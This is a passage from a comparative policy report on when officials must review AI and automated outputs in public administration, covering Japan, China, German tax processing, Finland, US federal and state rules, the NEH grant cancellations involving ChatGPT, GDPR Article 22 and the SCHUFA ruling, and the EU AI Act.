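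The duty to review content also depends on who receives the output, not on how much harm it could do. It covers a chatbot that gives opening hours. It doesn't clearly cover a model that recommends to an inspector how to handle a case, because that model serves staff, although a wrong recommendation could lead to an unjustified penalty. The inspector is supposed to treat the output as support, but the guidelines don't specify what the inspector must check. Japan's sheet would probably rate that use as high-risk at question A.

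The guidelines are vague about who answers for errors. Departments must set up a "responsibility system" that assigns safety duties to those who process the data, train the model and use it. Departments must also sign agreements with users about rights and responsibilities, audit the system's logs regularly and report safety incidents. But no provision names the official who is accountable when a model's mistake causes somebody to lose a benefit.

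Japan's rules are clearer about who is responsible. Under the Digital Agency's template, the employee takes responsibility for using an output and must be able to explain any decision based on it. The chief AI officer (CAIO) and the officials who run the system lead the response to serious problems. The employee's responsibility is a heavy burden because employees usually have no say in how many drafts arrive each day.

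### Which events the two texts name

| Event | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| A department plans a new use | Three questions; a report to the board if the use is probably high-risk | Testing before launch |
| An employee wants to use an output | The employee checks it, depending on the risk | The model stays in a supporting role |
| An output goes to the public unchecked | High rating and a report to the board | Content review, by a person or by software |
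| A major model update arrives | Officials check the quality before release | Departments update and improve models continuously |
| An employee builds an agent that acts unchecked | The ministry restricts it or requires a report before use | No specific check; departments may explore the use of agents |
| A serious error occurs | The employee reports it to the CAIO, who reports it to the board | The department handles and reports safety incidents |

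Japan's rules name events much more precisely than China's. An auditor could establish that a ministry released a major update without testing it, or that an employee used an unchecked agent without reporting it. It would be harder to prove that a Chinese department had failed to adopt "reasonable" measures or had let a model go beyond a supporting role. China's guidelines apply more widely, because they also address local offices, for which Japan's DS-920 is voluntary.

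Neither text makes a refused applicant's complaint a trigger for review. The complaints among Japan's examples of risk cases come from a copyright holder who wants an AI-generated work removed and a celebrity whose voice a system has imitated. Another example is false information that harms a user or a third party. This would fit Joan Pell's case if an error in the summary of her file led to a refusal, but someone in the ministry would first have to realise that the AI had caused the mistake.

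In Japan, a ministry would have to report the system to the board because it deals with benefits, and in China, the official would have to treat the summary as support. But neither text would require anyone to open her file because of a €500 gap between the application form and the payslips.

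## Germany and Finland: facts in the individual case send it to an official

German tax law lists events that require an official to handle a tax return. These are that the taxpayer writes a remark in a particular field, that her figures look risky, or that the return is selected at random. Finland has a more general rule, under which software may decide a case alone only if nothing in it still needs individual judgement.

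Germany's tax rules took effect in 2017 and Finland's in 2023, and neither country wrote them with generative AI in mind. They cover only decisions that software makes without a person, so these triggers don't apply when an official signs a refusal that a language model drafted.

### One tax return

Suppose Joan Pell lives in Germany and files her income tax return online. Her employer has already sent her wage data to the tax office, and those figures count as her own entries unless she enters different ones. She keeps her receipts at home, as most taxpayers now do. In the free-text field she writes that her nephew has lived with her since New Year and asks whether she can claim anything for him.

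Under section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*), software may assess a return alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A remark in the free-text field is such a reason. Section 150(7) requires this field on every return that software could assess alone, so that taxpayers can enter whatever they think an official should look at. Joan Pell's return therefore goes to an official.

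If she had left the field empty, her return could still have reached an official in three ways. Section 88(5) requires a tax office that uses a risk filter to provide all three. The filter is software that searches returns for signs that the state may lose tax. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of one German state, gives two examples of such signs: an item that the taxpayer declares for the first time, and a figure far from the previous year's. If nothing sends the return to an official, the software can issue the tax notice without anyone at the tax office knowing what she declared.

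| What sends the return to an official | Who or what sets it off | What the official should check |
|---|---|---|
| A remark in the free-text field | The taxpayer | The remark and anything it puts in doubt |
| A risk | The filter | In principle, only the points that the filter lists |
| Random selection | A draw | The whole return |
| An official's choice | The official | The whole return |

An official can therefore handle a tax return that the filter stopped for high travel costs and still leave a mistake in another line uncorrected.

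The filter also protects the state better than it protects Joan Pell. Section 88 obliges tax offices to consider facts in a taxpayer's favour, but an allowance she forgot to claim poses no risk of lost tax, so it would not trigger the filter. The free-text field is the main protection against mistakes that cost the taxpayer money. A benefits office that copied only the filter would find people who receive too much but miss the nephew.

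Tax offices are not allowed to publish details of the filter if that could endanger lawful and consistent taxation. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* confirms that the technical details are secret. This is reasonable up to a point, because if people knew that the filter ignored travel costs below €1,000, some would claim €999. But outsiders then can't check whom the filter singles out. The law requires regular reviews of whether the filter achieves its purpose, and the tax administration carries them out itself.

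### The free-text field

The field is a very simple trigger for software to detect, because the software only has to check whether it is empty. The federal chamber of tax advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer) had asked for the field while the law was under discussion. According to the chamber's *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, it lets taxpayers and advisers avert fully electronic processing. They can ask the office to examine a legal question, or declare that they have departed from the tax administration's reading of the law.

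Filling in the field is not always voluntary. PwC Deutschland's *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?* (2025) points out that the form instructs taxpayers to use it if they have further or different facts to report. The chamber warns that someone who knowingly leaves out a necessary remark could be accused of a tax offence. The field is therefore for requests and also for disclosures the taxpayer might prefer not to make.

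This gives cautious advisers a reason to write something every time. The chamber advised against doing so because it would defeat the purpose of automation and provoke a reaction from the authorities. It sensibly suggested using the field when an adviser would once have attached a covering letter.

Some advisers used the field for disclaimers instead. Misera (2019), an official at the federal finance ministry, passed on complaints from the states in the letter *Elektronische Abgabe der Steuererklärung*. Advisers had written that they couldn't guarantee knowing every official interpretation, or that they were transferring liability to the tax office. Misera asked the chamber to tell its members that such disclaimers have no procedural effect. But software that only checks whether the field is empty can't distinguish a disclaimer from Joan Pell's question, so an official would have to read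 both. The letter doesn't give the number of disclaimers.

### Random selection as a legal duty

German law lets a tax office use a risk filter only if random selection sends a "sufficient number" of returns to officials for a full examination. The law sets no percentage, and the sample size is a question for auditors. Rhineland-Palatinate cut its rate from 3% to 2%, the other states' level, starting with the 2018 tax year. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000 cases.

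These returns are meant to reveal what the filter misses, but they can do so only if officials examine them properly. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz reviewed 488 randomly selected assessments from four tax offices and found faults in 293 (60%). Officials had made errors of law in some and had not established the facts in others. They had set the tax too low by about €184,000 in total and too high by almost €9,000.

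The auditors saw no difference between these examinations and the ordinary ones, in which officials only work through the filter's list. In four out of five cases, the official had made no inquiries. Some officials hadn't even checked the distance between home and work when the taxpayer's figure was doubtful. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar findings.

The damage goes beyond the 293 assessments, because the federal and state working groups that adjust the filter rely mostly on results from the random sample. Suppose 20 of 100 randomly selected returns contain errors that the filter missed, and officials find errors in only five. The working groups will conclude that the filter misses errors in 5% of returns rather than 20%, and they may let more returns through.

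The state's tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before it trained them in the purpose of the random sample, and that they were already changing more returns. Even if they were, that doesn't show how many errors remain. The auditors wanted firmer instructions telling officials to check everything, ask for receipts, and not ignore small errors or settle for "credible and plausible". They also wanted a second person to sign off on these cases. The tax authority agreed to review its instructions but refused to require a sign-off for every random case, because the federal and state governments were working on a different system.

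This is the best evidence from either country on how such triggers work in practice, and it is discouraging. The law specified the event that required review, the software selected the returns and the officials received them, but their review was still poor.

### How many returns no official sees

The German states run the tax offices, and the share of returns that software handles alone varies between them. In Berlin, it rose from 4.35% of income tax cases in 2016 to 14.76% in 2020 and 25.34% in 2024, according to the city government's answer in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Schlüsselburg, 2025). In Baden-Württemberg, the share was 18% in 2025.

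Even in Berlin, officials handle about three-quarters of returns. The figures don't show how many of these the filter stopped and how many contained a remark. In 2024 the automated share was 32.92% in the district of Marzahn-Hellersdorf and 19.78% in Zehlendorf, presumably because more people in Zehlendorf have complicated incomes.

The government wanted software to settle a larger share of tax returns alone. It argued in its bill (Deutscher Bundestag, paper 18/7457) that without new rules, tax offices might eventually be unable to do their work as the constitution requires. As that share grows, the random sample matters more, because without it an official would see a mistake in those returns only if the taxpayer objected.

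### Decisions that involve discretion

Outside tax, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as enacted, lets software issue a decision alone only if another legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose, for instance whether to waive a debt. This rule is closer to a system-level trigger because it depends on the type of decision, which lawyers can usually determine before anyone applies.

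The Fiscal Code applies the same distinction to fines for late filing. A tax office may fine someone who files late, and in certain cases it normally must, such as when an annual return has not arrived within 14 months after the end of the year it covers. The code expressly allows fully automated fines only where the fine is compulsory.

The test doesn't catch every difficult case. Whether Joan Pell's nephew belongs to her household is not a matter of discretion, since the city has to apply the legal definition, but someone still has to find out where the boy lives. Germany has a separate provision for social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) examines alongside the other two. Section 31a uses the tax law's test of whether there is cause for an official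 to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant reports and the automatic procedure would not pick up, such as what Joan Pell wrote in her handwritten note.

### Finland: no individual judgement left to make

Finland's parliament approved general rules on automated decisions on 23 February 2023. They took effect on 1 May, and authorities had 18 months to adapt systems already in use, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*. The rules apply across public administration, including to the Tax Administration, which can partly or completely automate decisions on tax matters.

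Finland's Administrative Procedure Act allows software to decide a case that needs no individual judgement. If part of a case needs judgement, an official must deal with that part first, as the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains. An official could decide that the nephew belongs to Joan Pell's household, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. This division of labour is good because the official spends time only on the question that requires a person.

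At the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, an official takes over if a case needs further investigation or an individual assessment. The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) refers matters that don't meet the conditions for automation to a person, according to its *Automated decision-making*. It also adopts a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, setting out the grounds and the laws that apply.

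The Finnish trigger covers more situations than the German list, but it is harder to detect. Software can easily check whether a field contains text or a figure has doubled, but it can detect that a case needs judgement only if somebody has specified signs to check for, such as a missing document or an attached letter. If the authority hasn't thought of children in a relative's care, the software may treat Joan Pell as a routine applicant who lives alone.

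She would then have to ask for a review herself. The Legal Register Centre tells people when software has decided their case, and anyone who receives a negative decision can apply for an administrative review. The notice also explains how. A request that points to an overlooked fact will usually need individual judgement, so by the law's own logic a person should handle it. As in Canada, though, the review comes only after the refusal. (Data protection law gives people in both countries further rights.)

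### When a language model can read the remarks

A language model could sort the remarks in German tax returns. It could recognise a disclaimer, a greeting or "see last year", and send only substantive remarks to an official. This would save work, but the model's output would then determine which taxpayers get human review.

If 3,000 of 10,000 remarks on tax returns are useless and an official needs five minutes for each remark, a model that discards all the useless ones saves 250 hours. If it also wrongly discards 1% of the other 7,000, 70 people who asked for an official don't get one. They would probably never find out, because a tax notice that ignores a remark looks much like one from an official who read it and disagreed. The people most likely to have their remarks discarded are those who express themselves badly or don't know which facts matter, and they need an official more than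 a tax adviser does.

Present law probably would not allow this. Section 150(7) depends on what the taxpayer thinks an official should see, and a model that filters out remarks as irrelevant would override that view. The finance ministry already treats disclaimers as having no procedural effect, which is a fair argument for ignoring them but not for letting a model judge every other remark. A tax office could deal with most of the problem more simply by adding the question "Do you want an official to read this?" to the form.

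Models would be more useful for adding cases to those that officials review. Joan Pell put the decisive fact in a handwritten note, where a trigger that checks one field would never find it. A model could search letters and attachments for such facts and send the file to an official, much as the British pensions department's software does with incoming post. If the model sends a file unnecessarily, an official loses a few minutes. Tax and benefits offices should let language models send cases to officials, but not let them cancel a review that a person has asked for.

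Baden-Württemberg has so far kept AI out of this process. In *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, state parliament members Hoffmann and Weber (2026) asked about a remark they attributed to the finance minister, that AI already handled 18% of income tax returns. The ministry answered in January 2026 that the 18% were returns that had passed the ordinary risk filter, and that AI played no part in processing them. The state's tax offices use AI for research that involves no personal data and to summarize or translate public information.

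Finland's limit is built into the law. The legal researcher Hirvonen (2023) notes that the government's bill covered only "rule-based" automation, and Traficom doesn't use learning AI in its automated decisions. A model that only sorted remarks would not issue decisions itself, but it would determine which cases the software decides alone. Finnish authorities should therefore apply the same limit to it.

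## United States: high-impact uses and the cancelled humanities grants

In Germany and Finland, certain details in a person's file send it to an official. The main US federal rule, like Canada's, depends on the kind of use, but it lets each agency decide how much human review a use needs. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or memorandum M-25-21, sets extra duties for AI that counts as "high-impact". Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, signed it on 3 April 2025.

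The memo binds federal agencies, including independent regulators, but not states or cities. It doesn't apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI.

### What makes a use high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. This includes effects on a person's civil liberties, health, or access to housing, credit, work or critical government services.

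The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the output is a principal basis for what they do. Generative AI could easily turn up in several of them:

- deciding who gets critical federal benefits, loans or public housing, and who stays eligible
- preparing risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country
- hiring, promoting or dismissing federal employees
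- translating, if the reply is legally binding or the conversation directly informs a decision
- blocking protected speech or limiting its reach

An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Presuming that these uses are high-impact is useful because anyone who wants fewer safeguards has to justify that choice.

Whether a tool counts as high-impact can depend on the term "principal basis", which the memo doesn't define. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a benefits process without being high-impact, as long as its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Suppose Joan Pell applied to a federal agency for public housing, and the model only summarized her file. The summary would be a convenience if the official read the whole file, but the basis of a refusal if the official read nothing else. The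 agency has to classify the tool without knowing how much of the file the official will read. Canada's directive avoids this difficulty by covering software that merely supports a decision.

A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the category just because an official signs off. The memo is stricter here than Japan's sheet, where a planned check can lower the rating.

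### What the agency must then do

The memo sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. Several of them involve a person, but most come with a qualification.

| Practice | When a person gets involved | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before launch and after a significant modification | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
| Monitoring | Periodically | Human review "where feasible" |
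| Human oversight | The agency decides | "Suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | The agency decides | "When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Appeal | When someone contests a decision | "When appropriate" |

The oversight practice is the vaguest, because an agency could have an official decide every case or only look at monthly statistics, and defend either as suitable. Under Canada's directive, a system with comparable effects would normally reach Level III, where a person makes every final decision.

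A fail-safe limits the harm when a system goes wrong. For an AI agent that stops housing payments, it could be a rule that payments continue until an official confirms the stop. But an agency that has always stopped payments immediately could argue that this rule is inconsistent with its existing practices. The memo's example is the opposite case, a safety mechanism that must act immediately, without waiting for approval.

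Only the appeal practice is tied to an event in one person's case. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and the procedure shouldn't burden them unnecessarily. Agencies may use an existing appeals process. According to a footnote, the memo creates no rights for the public, so Joan Pell couldn't rely on it in court if nobody answered her.

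The reassessment after a significant modification is a system-level novelty trigger and is broader than Canada's. It covers any update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier tests or training materials misleading. A new model version could qualify, but only if someone tests it and notices the difference.

### Waivers, pilots and the 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices for their high-impact uses. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

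A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a long backlog might well claim that human review is such an impediment. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

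The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state publicly that it has none. The same applies to any decision that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact. An agency that keeps the oversight practice but interprets "suitable" loosely doesn't have to publish such a summary, so the weakest oversight may be the hardest for outsiders to find.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no limit on the number of people or months. A wrong refusal during a pilot harms the applicant as much as one after launch, and Canada sensibly covers pilots that contribute to decisions about real clients.

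### Oregon and New York City: a check before release

Some states and cities call for human review before an output leaves the office. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) asks for it before distribution or decision. A responsible individual must confirm that the output is correct and appropriate, and should honestly be able to say, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". The documentation for each use should state what must be reviewed, who may review it and who gives final approval.

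In Oregon, an event triggers review, so nobody has to judge whether an output was a "principal basis" for anything. The proof of review is weaker, because in many cases sending the document or closing a ticket is enough, even though the person who did so may not have read the text. Agencies keep a review log only if they consider it appropriate.

For low-risk internal uses, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and citations. In Joan Pell's summary, the €1,900 would pass because it matches the payslips, and the reviewer would have nothing to check about the nephew because the summary doesn't mention him. Her case would presumably count as higher-risk. Oregon calls for more detailed requirements for such uses but doesn't specify them.

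Oregon also makes an exception for repetitive work. When software reads scanned documents, checking a sample may count as sufficient review. Suppose the software reads 10,000 payslips and misreads 50 of them, or one in 200. Staff who check 5% of the payslips would find about two or three of the errors. That may be enough to show that the software has a problem, but the other errors will stay in applicants' figures unless someone looks for them.

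New York City is less strict. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance*, revised in December 2025, tells staff to check outputs even when they look right and to bring in subject experts "where relevant". It calls for human review especially where content affects people's rights or services. Its examples of poor practice include publishing AI-written answers to common questions without employee review.

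Unlike Oregon's form, the guidance asks whether an agency has enough people to check the outputs, now and in future. It warns that checking can take up all the time the tool saves. An agency that answers honestly may find that it shouldn't use the tool.

The guidance warns that agents may run faulty code and lose data, and it defines three levels of autonomy for them. A "supervised" system needs explicit permission from its operator before it acts, a "monitored" one acts unless the operator overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" one acts without any intervention. Requiring permission before each action would be an action-level trigger, but these levels appear only in the glossary, which doesn't specify which one an agency must use if it wants an agent to stop somebody's payments.

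### Nevada: a referee signs every draft

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows what review of every output might look like in a benefits system. Under the plan, described in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state holds the hearing by video. A Google model then compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. An appeals referee, the state employee who decides such cases, then verifies the findings and the law.

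The state employment department says a referee takes three hours on average to review a hearing and write a ruling, while the model takes five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* is more cautious, reporting a cut from several hours to five minutes "in some cases". Neither figure includes the human check, which a department spokesperson later said adds 10 to 30 minutes, according to Carson Now.

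The project has moved slowly. The state started working with Google in September 2023 and approved the contract in August 2024. Route Fifty wrote about the new procedure in May 2025 as if it were already running, but in about March 2026 The Nevada Independent still described it as a plan. The department had been testing the tool on old appeals, and the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents in the appeal. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed, but teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

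The pandemic backlog that prompted the project has subsided, according to Arab Times (2026), so speed matters less than it did in 2023. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which carries the state's own description of the tool, gives another reason for using it, which is to apply the law consistently across cases. Consistency is a benefit if the tool interprets the law correctly, but a tool that misinterprets a law will repeat the error across cases.

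State senator Dina Neal complained that people don't have to consent before their appeal goes through the tool. A lawmaker named Daly feared that referees would come to rely on it: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the view that the tool will save as much time as the state hopes only if the review is very cursory.

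The last objection goes too far if the department's average of three hours per appeal is right, because referees who spent a full hour checking each draft would still save two-thirds of that time. An opinion article in The Nevada Independent makes the fairer point that simple appeals never took three hours, so there is little time to save on them. However, the department expects each check to take 10 to 30 minutes, and referees can easily come to treat that target as a limit.

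Whether half an hour is enough depends on who checks the draft. A referee who ran the hearing has heard the witnesses and will probably notice if one witness's testimony is missing from the draft. A referee who wasn't there would have to read the transcript and the documents to notice this, which is most of the original work.

The contract requires 90% accuracy, according to the opinion article. If that means nine correct rulings in ten, referees would have to find about 100 wrong drafts among 1,000. Trials of officials who review AI advice give a better idea of how many the referees would catch. A wrong statute in a polished ruling is hard to spot in ten minutes.

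The memo doesn't bind Nevada. If a federal agency used the same tool, its work would fall under the presumed high-impact category for deciding requests for critical benefits, and a draft that becomes the ruling is plainly a principal basis for it. Nevada's own rule is more precise than this category of use because it names the event that requires review. When the tool produces a ruling, a referee must sign it before it takes effect.

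The memo's appeal practice fits this case badly because it is designed for AI that helps make the first decision, with a person reviewing that decision if someone appeals. In Nevada, the model would work on the appeal itself, so the review meant to protect people from a bad decision would start with another machine-written draft.

Nevada could improve its rule with little extra work by having the referee who ran the hearing note the likely outcome in one line before opening the draft. If the draft gave a different outcome, the referee would have to go back to the evidence. Software could detect the disagreement without measuring the model's confidence, though it would miss cases in which the referee and the draft were both wrong.

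### The humanities grants: what ChatGPT was asked

In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and public programmes. The best account of how this happened is the 7 May 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) on two lawsuits brought by scholars' and writers' organisations and individual grantees.

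NEH staff had rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how much they involved subjects that President Trump's executive orders had targeted, mainly diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of DOGE, the cost-cutting service that the president created in 2025, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

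Fox went through the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

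The question was very likely to produce a yes, since almost any humanities project relates to somebody's culture or history. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would give insight into Jewish thought. Its output described a project to digitize old medical books with movable flaps as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

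Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the final lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". The lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington. ChatGPT didn't choose all of the cancelled grants. Staff ratings put some on the lists, and the court certified a separate subclass for grants with no DEI mark.

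### Who looked at the answers

The lists went to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of NEH. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he saw that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects whose explanations showed no DEI component should keep their money, and added, "it's your decision".

Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name under them and sent them from an address outside the agency. The letter quoted in the ruling gave the president's agenda as a reason and did not mention DEI or AI.

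McDonald examined the output and found errors, but this wasn't human review because he had no power to change the result. Fox and Cavanaugh had that power, but they consulted only the short project descriptions. Those descriptions were enough to cast doubt on an answer like the one about the flap books. The grantees were also poorly placed to object, because their letters gave them no explanation to dispute.

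ChatGPT's part in the process became known only because the grantees sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them mentioned generative AI. After the court ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

### What the court held

The court declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government chose which grants to cancel based on the viewpoints it associated with them. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority to select or cancel NEH grants. The government must withdraw the letters and may not cancel the grants again on similar grounds, but the court didn't order it to pay any money.

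The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Judge McMahon rejected this excuse, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The ruling doesn't forbid agencies from using AI to sort grants, and it isn't based on the lack of a human check.

### Which trigger would have applied

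Vought signed the memo on 3 April 2025, a day after Fox had sent most of the letters, so its rules came too late for these grants. Its specific categories wouldn't have fitted the grants neatly either. A research grant is hardly a "critical" benefit, and it is debatable whether withdrawing money from a book limits the reach of protected speech. The memo's general definition fits better, because the cancellations clearly affected civil liberties. Where staff had marked a grant "not applicable" and it went on the list because ChatGPT answered yes, that answer was also a principal basis for the cancellation.

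All of this still depends on categories of use, and an agency can't categorize a use until somebody reports it. Fox needed only a spreadsheet and a chatbot. A chief AI officer who knew as little as McDonald did could not have classified that use.

Two clear events could have triggered review. One was the contradiction between the staff's "not applicable" and ChatGPT's "yes", which a spreadsheet formula could have found in every row where it occurred. The other was the cancellation itself, since cancellations were rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only "a couple" in about two decades at the agency. Canada's veterans department requires an employee to read the whole file unless the summary supports approval. A similar rule would have made someone open the applications.

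A federal rule should require human review after both events. That review would not have saved these grants, though, if the people who wanted to cancel them also made the final decision. The reviewer would also have needed permission to question the purpose of the cancellations. The court found that cancelling a grant for being DEI-related was unlawful whether or not the label was correct. An official who checked only ChatGPT's accuracy would have saved the grant for medical books with flaps but approved the cancellation of every project that really was about diversity.

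## European Union and United Kingdom: the affected person's right to a human

The American memo directs agencies to offer appeals but gives the public no rights. Under data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom, a person can usually demand that a human review an important decision made about them by software alone. The request triggers the review even if nobody at the agency suspects a mistake.

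The word "alone" is open to dispute. If an official signed Joan Pell's refusal, she and the city could disagree about whether he had done more than sign it.

### Article 22: software that decides alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

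- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable protections
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Benefits offices mostly need the legal authorisation exception, for which Article 22 leaves the protections to the law authorising the software. An introductory recital lists human intervention among these protections, but recitals only guide interpretation. How Joan Pell reaches an official therefore depends partly on national legislation, such as the German and Finnish rules.

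A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, as a benefit refusal, a tax bill or a fine does. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The ICO's draft guidance gives the example of software freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud, which may leave the owner unable to pay for anything. There is rarely any doubt that a benefits office's decisions have one of these effects.

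The draft also distinguishes making a decision from applying a fixed rule. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, a person made that decision and the till applies it. A system makes its own decision when it evaluates personal information. By that reasoning, software that compares a verified income with €1,600 might only be applying the city's rule, while a language model that works out Joan Pell's income from payslips and a handwritten note is evaluating her circumstances.

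"Solely" is the hardest word to interpret. Typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system. The ICO does accept that a human is involved when a personnel manager reviews records flagged by a clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. The manager relies on the system's data but still makes the decision.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early version of the ICO's view, that a decision signed off by a person may still count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, but it offers this as advice on good oversight, not as an interpretation of the law.

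### SCHUFA: a score that was already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

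If that argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had no recourse, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly decided nothing. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers' loan applications when the score was poor.

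Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, concludes from the European case law on credit scores that an organisation can't avoid responsibility by leaving the technical part to a supplier and the final decision to somebody else. British courts don't have to follow such rulings but do take account of them.

This reasoning extends easily to a language model's recommendation. It points to one outcome, much as a low score does, and if officials nearly always follow it, the recommendation is in effect the decision. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the model is in effect deciding. If officials accept 97 of 100 recommended refusals, the model may have been right 97 times, or the officials may have accepted its recommendations without opening the files.

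In 2025, an Austrian court considered whether a process using software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work was solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, several controls counted against that view. The employment service trained its advisers to make their own assessment, and they routinely scrutinised the results and discussed them with jobseekers. The service also kept records, and jobseekers could obtain an independent review. An agency that uses generated recommendations could collect the same kinds of evidence, and if it can't, it should assume that its decisions are solely automated.

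A summary is a harder case because it recommends nothing. The summary of Joan Pell's file omits her nephew, so an official who reads only the summary will apply the limit for a single person, which is correct on the facts given, and refuse her. The omission determines the result as much as a bad score would.

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a probability, so a court would have to extend it to cover generated text. One reasonable objection is that human colleagues also write incomplete summaries, and if every summary could be a decision, Article 22 would apply to much of the software in a government office. A narrower rule would avoid this. If an official refuses someone after reading only a generated summary, the agency should treat the refusal as automated. Otherwise, agencies could ask the model for a paragraph instead of a number and recreate the gap that the Court closed.

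### The AI Act: oversight duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not the software decides alone. These include systems for public benefits and many used in policing, migration and the courts.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, here the city, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The city must also tell applicants if a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Joan Pell would then learn about the model even if an official had signed the letter.

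Neither article gives a general rule for when the overseer must open a particular file. A city could appoint a well-trained official and give him a stop button, yet have no rule that sends him the case with two conflicting incomes. The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

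Some tools in these fields fall outside the high-risk category. Shoosmiths notes that the Act allows exceptions for software that performs preparatory tasks or improves work that people have done. A supplier could argue that summarising a file is preparatory. It would be much harder to argue this about recommending a refusal, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

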